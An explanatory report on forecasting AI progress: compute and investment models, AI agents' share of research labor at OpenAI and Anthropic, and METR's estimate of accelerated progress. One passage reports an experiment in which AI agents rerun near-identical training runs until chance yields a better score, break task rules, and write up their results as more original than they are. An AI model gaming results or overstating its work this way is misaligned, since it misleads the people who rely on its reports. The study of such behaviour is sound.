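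The higher cost of building capacity quickly restrains growth, and energy supply and the heat from large-scale computing can also constrain it. Users of *GATE* can also set a ceiling on hardware efficiency. If chips can improve at most another 100-fold, and they improve 1.4-fold a year, they will reach the ceiling in just under 14 years. After that, physical compute can grow only as fast as spending. The ceiling would therefore affect a thirty-year forecast much more than a five-year one.

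Users of Epoch AI's model can change how much algorithmic progress research spending produces. But the model represents all of this progress with a single multiplier that applies equally to training runs of every size. Epoch AI acknowledges this simplification, which leaves out the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found.

### What changes if investors are wrong?

A simplified version of the planner's problem shows why foresight matters. Suppose a $1 trillion investment would automate work worth $3 trillion if the tasks turn out to be easy for AI, but only $0.4 trillion if they are hard. A planner with perfect foresight invests only if the tasks are easy.

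Real investors have to guess whether the tasks are easy. If they think there is a 50% chance, they expect to get back $1.7 trillion, so they invest, but they lose $0.6 trillion if the tasks turn out to be hard. If they put the chance at 20%, they expect to get back $0.92 trillion and don't invest. Then nobody develops the capability, even if the tasks are easy.

Investors can also learn as they go. If a $0.1 trillion trial would reveal how hard the tasks are, the pessimists should pay for it, because a 20% chance of a $2 trillion profit is worth $0.4 trillion. An optional part of *GATE* models similar learning by giving investors uncertain beliefs about how much compute automation requires and updating those beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce investment, although a company that fears shortages more than idle chips may invest more.

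A second option represents investors who ignore the benefits their research brings to others. These investors spend too little on research even if they forecast their own profits correctly.

Overoptimism can do lasting damage if it ends in a crash. The table shows the totals after three years, starting from 4-fold growth in compute and 3-fold growth in efficiency and using the equation for ideas with λ = 1.

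| Growth in compute from now on | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 64 times | 27 times | 1,728 times |
| 2-fold a year | 8 times | 8.6 times | 68 times |
| None | No change | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |

If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still become more efficient, but a forecaster who assumed steady 3-fold progress would overestimate efficiency about sevenfold by the third year. A crash might also make existing capabilities cheaper for a while, which a projection of effective compute at the frontier wouldn't show.

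### When AI supplies the research labor

To include researchers, Whitfill and colleagues combine compute with labor, L, and get this long-run rate:

g_A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L]

The weight α describes how much labor matters compared with compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated α at about 0.67 and λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values, if the research staff grows 1.6-fold a year and compute grows 4-fold, efficiency improves about 2.1-fold a year.

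Now suppose AI agents do all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more agents or smarter ones, so labor grows in line with effective compute, and g_L = g_A + g_E. Solving for g_A gives:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E / (1 − α × λ/β)

With the same estimates, efficiency would improve about 37-fold a year.

The product α × λ/β determines whether this process could continue without more chips. If it is above 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a software-only singularity. Here it is 0.64, and at any value below 1 each round of improvement is smaller than the last, so progress fades if compute stops growing. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realize, so 0.64 isn't strong evidence that the true value is below 1.

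The equation also lets labor replace compute without limit. Ten times as many researchers would increase research input by a factor of 10^0.67 ≈ 4.7 without any more chips. But if every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of chip time and the chips are already fully used, extra researchers can only help choose better experiments, not run more of them.

Research may also be difficult to divide among many workers, even with plenty of chips. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that standard growth models wrongly allow unlimited numbers of researchers to work in parallel. In practice, someone has to split up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Trammell concludes that these constraints could delay or prevent a technological singularity.

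### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how much labor AI agents already supply. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

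The success rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. The table's second and fourth figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's results.

| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
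| Writing code to serve models | 25% |

These results suggest that L, the amount of research labor, is growing fast. By October, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. But a day of an agent's work isn't equal to a day of a researcher's. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

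The agents also do little of the planning. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output, which OpenAI sorted using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI. People came up with all the central ideas that researchers named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

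A survey of 101 research staff gives a rough estimate of α. To keep their agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If research output is E^(1−α) × L^α, where E is compute and L is headcount, the compute loss would leave 0.7^(1−α) of output and the staff loss would leave 0.6^α. Because both losses are weighed against the same agents, they should reduce output equally, which gives an α of about 0.41. The agents would then be raising output by about 23%.

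This α is well below 0.67, which would make compute more important than Ho and Whitfill's estimate implies. But the answers are weak evidence because they are hypothetical and come from people who have never had to make the trade. A team might also cope with fewer chips for three months but not for three years.

OpenAI's use of agents has grown much more than its models' rate of improvement. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI only began using agents widely during 2026, so much of their effect may not yet appear in finished models.

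### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR found a bigger effect at Anthropic after spending 11 weeks there examining internal data and interviewing employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

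A 1.9-fold faster pace is difficult to explain if progress depends only on compute. If training compute was growing 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, and index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, efficiency would have to improve 28-fold a year to produce that pace with no change in compute growth. A sudden rise in experimental compute could explain some of the speed-up without any help from AI. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experimental compute for the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident.

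The 28-fold figure depends heavily on the estimated speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods, and that METR got 1.4 when it included all developers' models. A pace 1.4 times as fast would need only 8-fold efficiency growth, and a pace 1.1 times as fast would need less than 4-fold. The index may also overstate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

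Other evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion but is even harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. METR gave these polls very little weight. METR's Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was of similar quality, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

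Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

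The result surprised some researchers who study the question closely. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and were asked to invent a way of improving a model after pretraining. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed technique that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes, as the comparison. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

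Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for time and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task. Sol's method also seemed to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. A company using such agents would need people to check every result, which would reduce the labor the agents save.

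Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Making the idea work was evidently an obstacle for these agents, in addition to finding it.

In the equation, this experiment is relevant to how much improvement agents get from a given amount of experimental compute when they direct it. The result is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which show agents helping people run experiments, because that help can speed up research well before agents can do it alone. Together, the two results suggest that the formula for fully automated research, with its 37-fold rate, doesn't describe 2026.

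One invention is a small sample, and another might have given a different result. The few other tests gave similar results, however. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026; summarized in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*) gave agents two research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers.

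### Why chips may still set the pace

If a researcher spends two days preparing an experiment that then runs for five, an agent that makes the preparation ten times as fast shortens the whole cycle from 7 days to 5.2, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The researcher could prepare several experiments at once, but only if there are chips to run them.

OpenAI expects compute to become more of a constraint as agents remove others. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown a lot, so agents may not be the only cause.

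On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. The following week, the computing it assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved so much of that computing to other models that total use hardly changed. Chips were scarce, and researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for them.

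Agents also need chips to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. The list price overstates OpenAI's cost, but the same hardware could have served customers or run experiments. An advance that makes inference cheaper therefore lets a company use more AI research labor as well as sell more answers.

### What the models leave out

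Neither model covers the whole path from an investment to something a customer can use.

| | Whitfill and colleagues | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of investment | OpenAI's projected spending | A planner's choice |
| AI that does AI research | Left out | Mainly through a richer economy |
| Inference capacity | Left out | Included |
| Release decisions | Left out | Left out |
| Market power | Left out | Left out |
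| Copying between firms | Left out | Left out |
| Sudden advances | Left out | Uncertain beliefs, but smooth progress |

Both models project only capability or automation, so they would have shown no change in June 2026, when the US government's order took Claude Fable 5 off the market. For the same reason, they can't predict how long a developer will limit a model to internal use or selected partners.

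Leaving out market power affects investment as well as prices. A planner builds any model whose total benefits exceed its costs, but a company may not build one that competitors could soon copy. *GATE* partly represents this problem through an option for research that benefits others, but users have to choose the size of the investment shortfall. Zhang and Zhang's simulations do include rival firms.

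Copying also changes who can supply a capability. We might be able to use OpenAI's projected spending to estimate when OpenAI will reach a given time horizon, but not when an open-weight model will. *GATE* has one stock of effective compute for the whole economy, so it doesn't model gaps between developers.

Smooth curves also miss the timing of jumps, such as the one in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026. A smooth model might get the average right but nearly every individual year wrong. Those errors matter to a company with debts to repay.

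### How to tell which model is right

The most direct test would be a large slowdown in compute growth. If chips are the main constraint, efficiency should improve more slowly within a year or two, and time horizons should then grow more slowly too. If efficiency holds up because agents are doing more of the work, the labor term matters more than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Comparing companies that are short of chips with those that have plenty could provide an earlier answer.

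Developers could also run internal experiments. A manager at OpenAI or Anthropic could give some teams twice the usual compute, give others twice the usual agent budget and leave the rest unchanged, then compare how many of each group's ideas end up in the next model. This would measure α much better than asking staff what they would give up. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

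Comparing agent use with progress will be informative even without an experiment. If the amount of agent work at OpenAI grows another tenfold and its capability index still rises by about 16 points a year, then chips, human judgment or the difficulty of finding ideas must be holding progress back. If the index rises faster while compute growth stays the same, as METR found at Anthropic, AI labor becomes a more convincing explanation. Independent access to token counts, experimental compute and unreleased models' scores would make either result easier to trust.

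For *GATE*, the timing of investment matters most. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined spending plans for 2026 during the year, whereas investors with perfect foresight would never revise their plans in response to a new model or a quarter's sales. The increase fits the version of *GATE* in which investors learn as they go, so forecasting supply also requires predicting what will surprise them.
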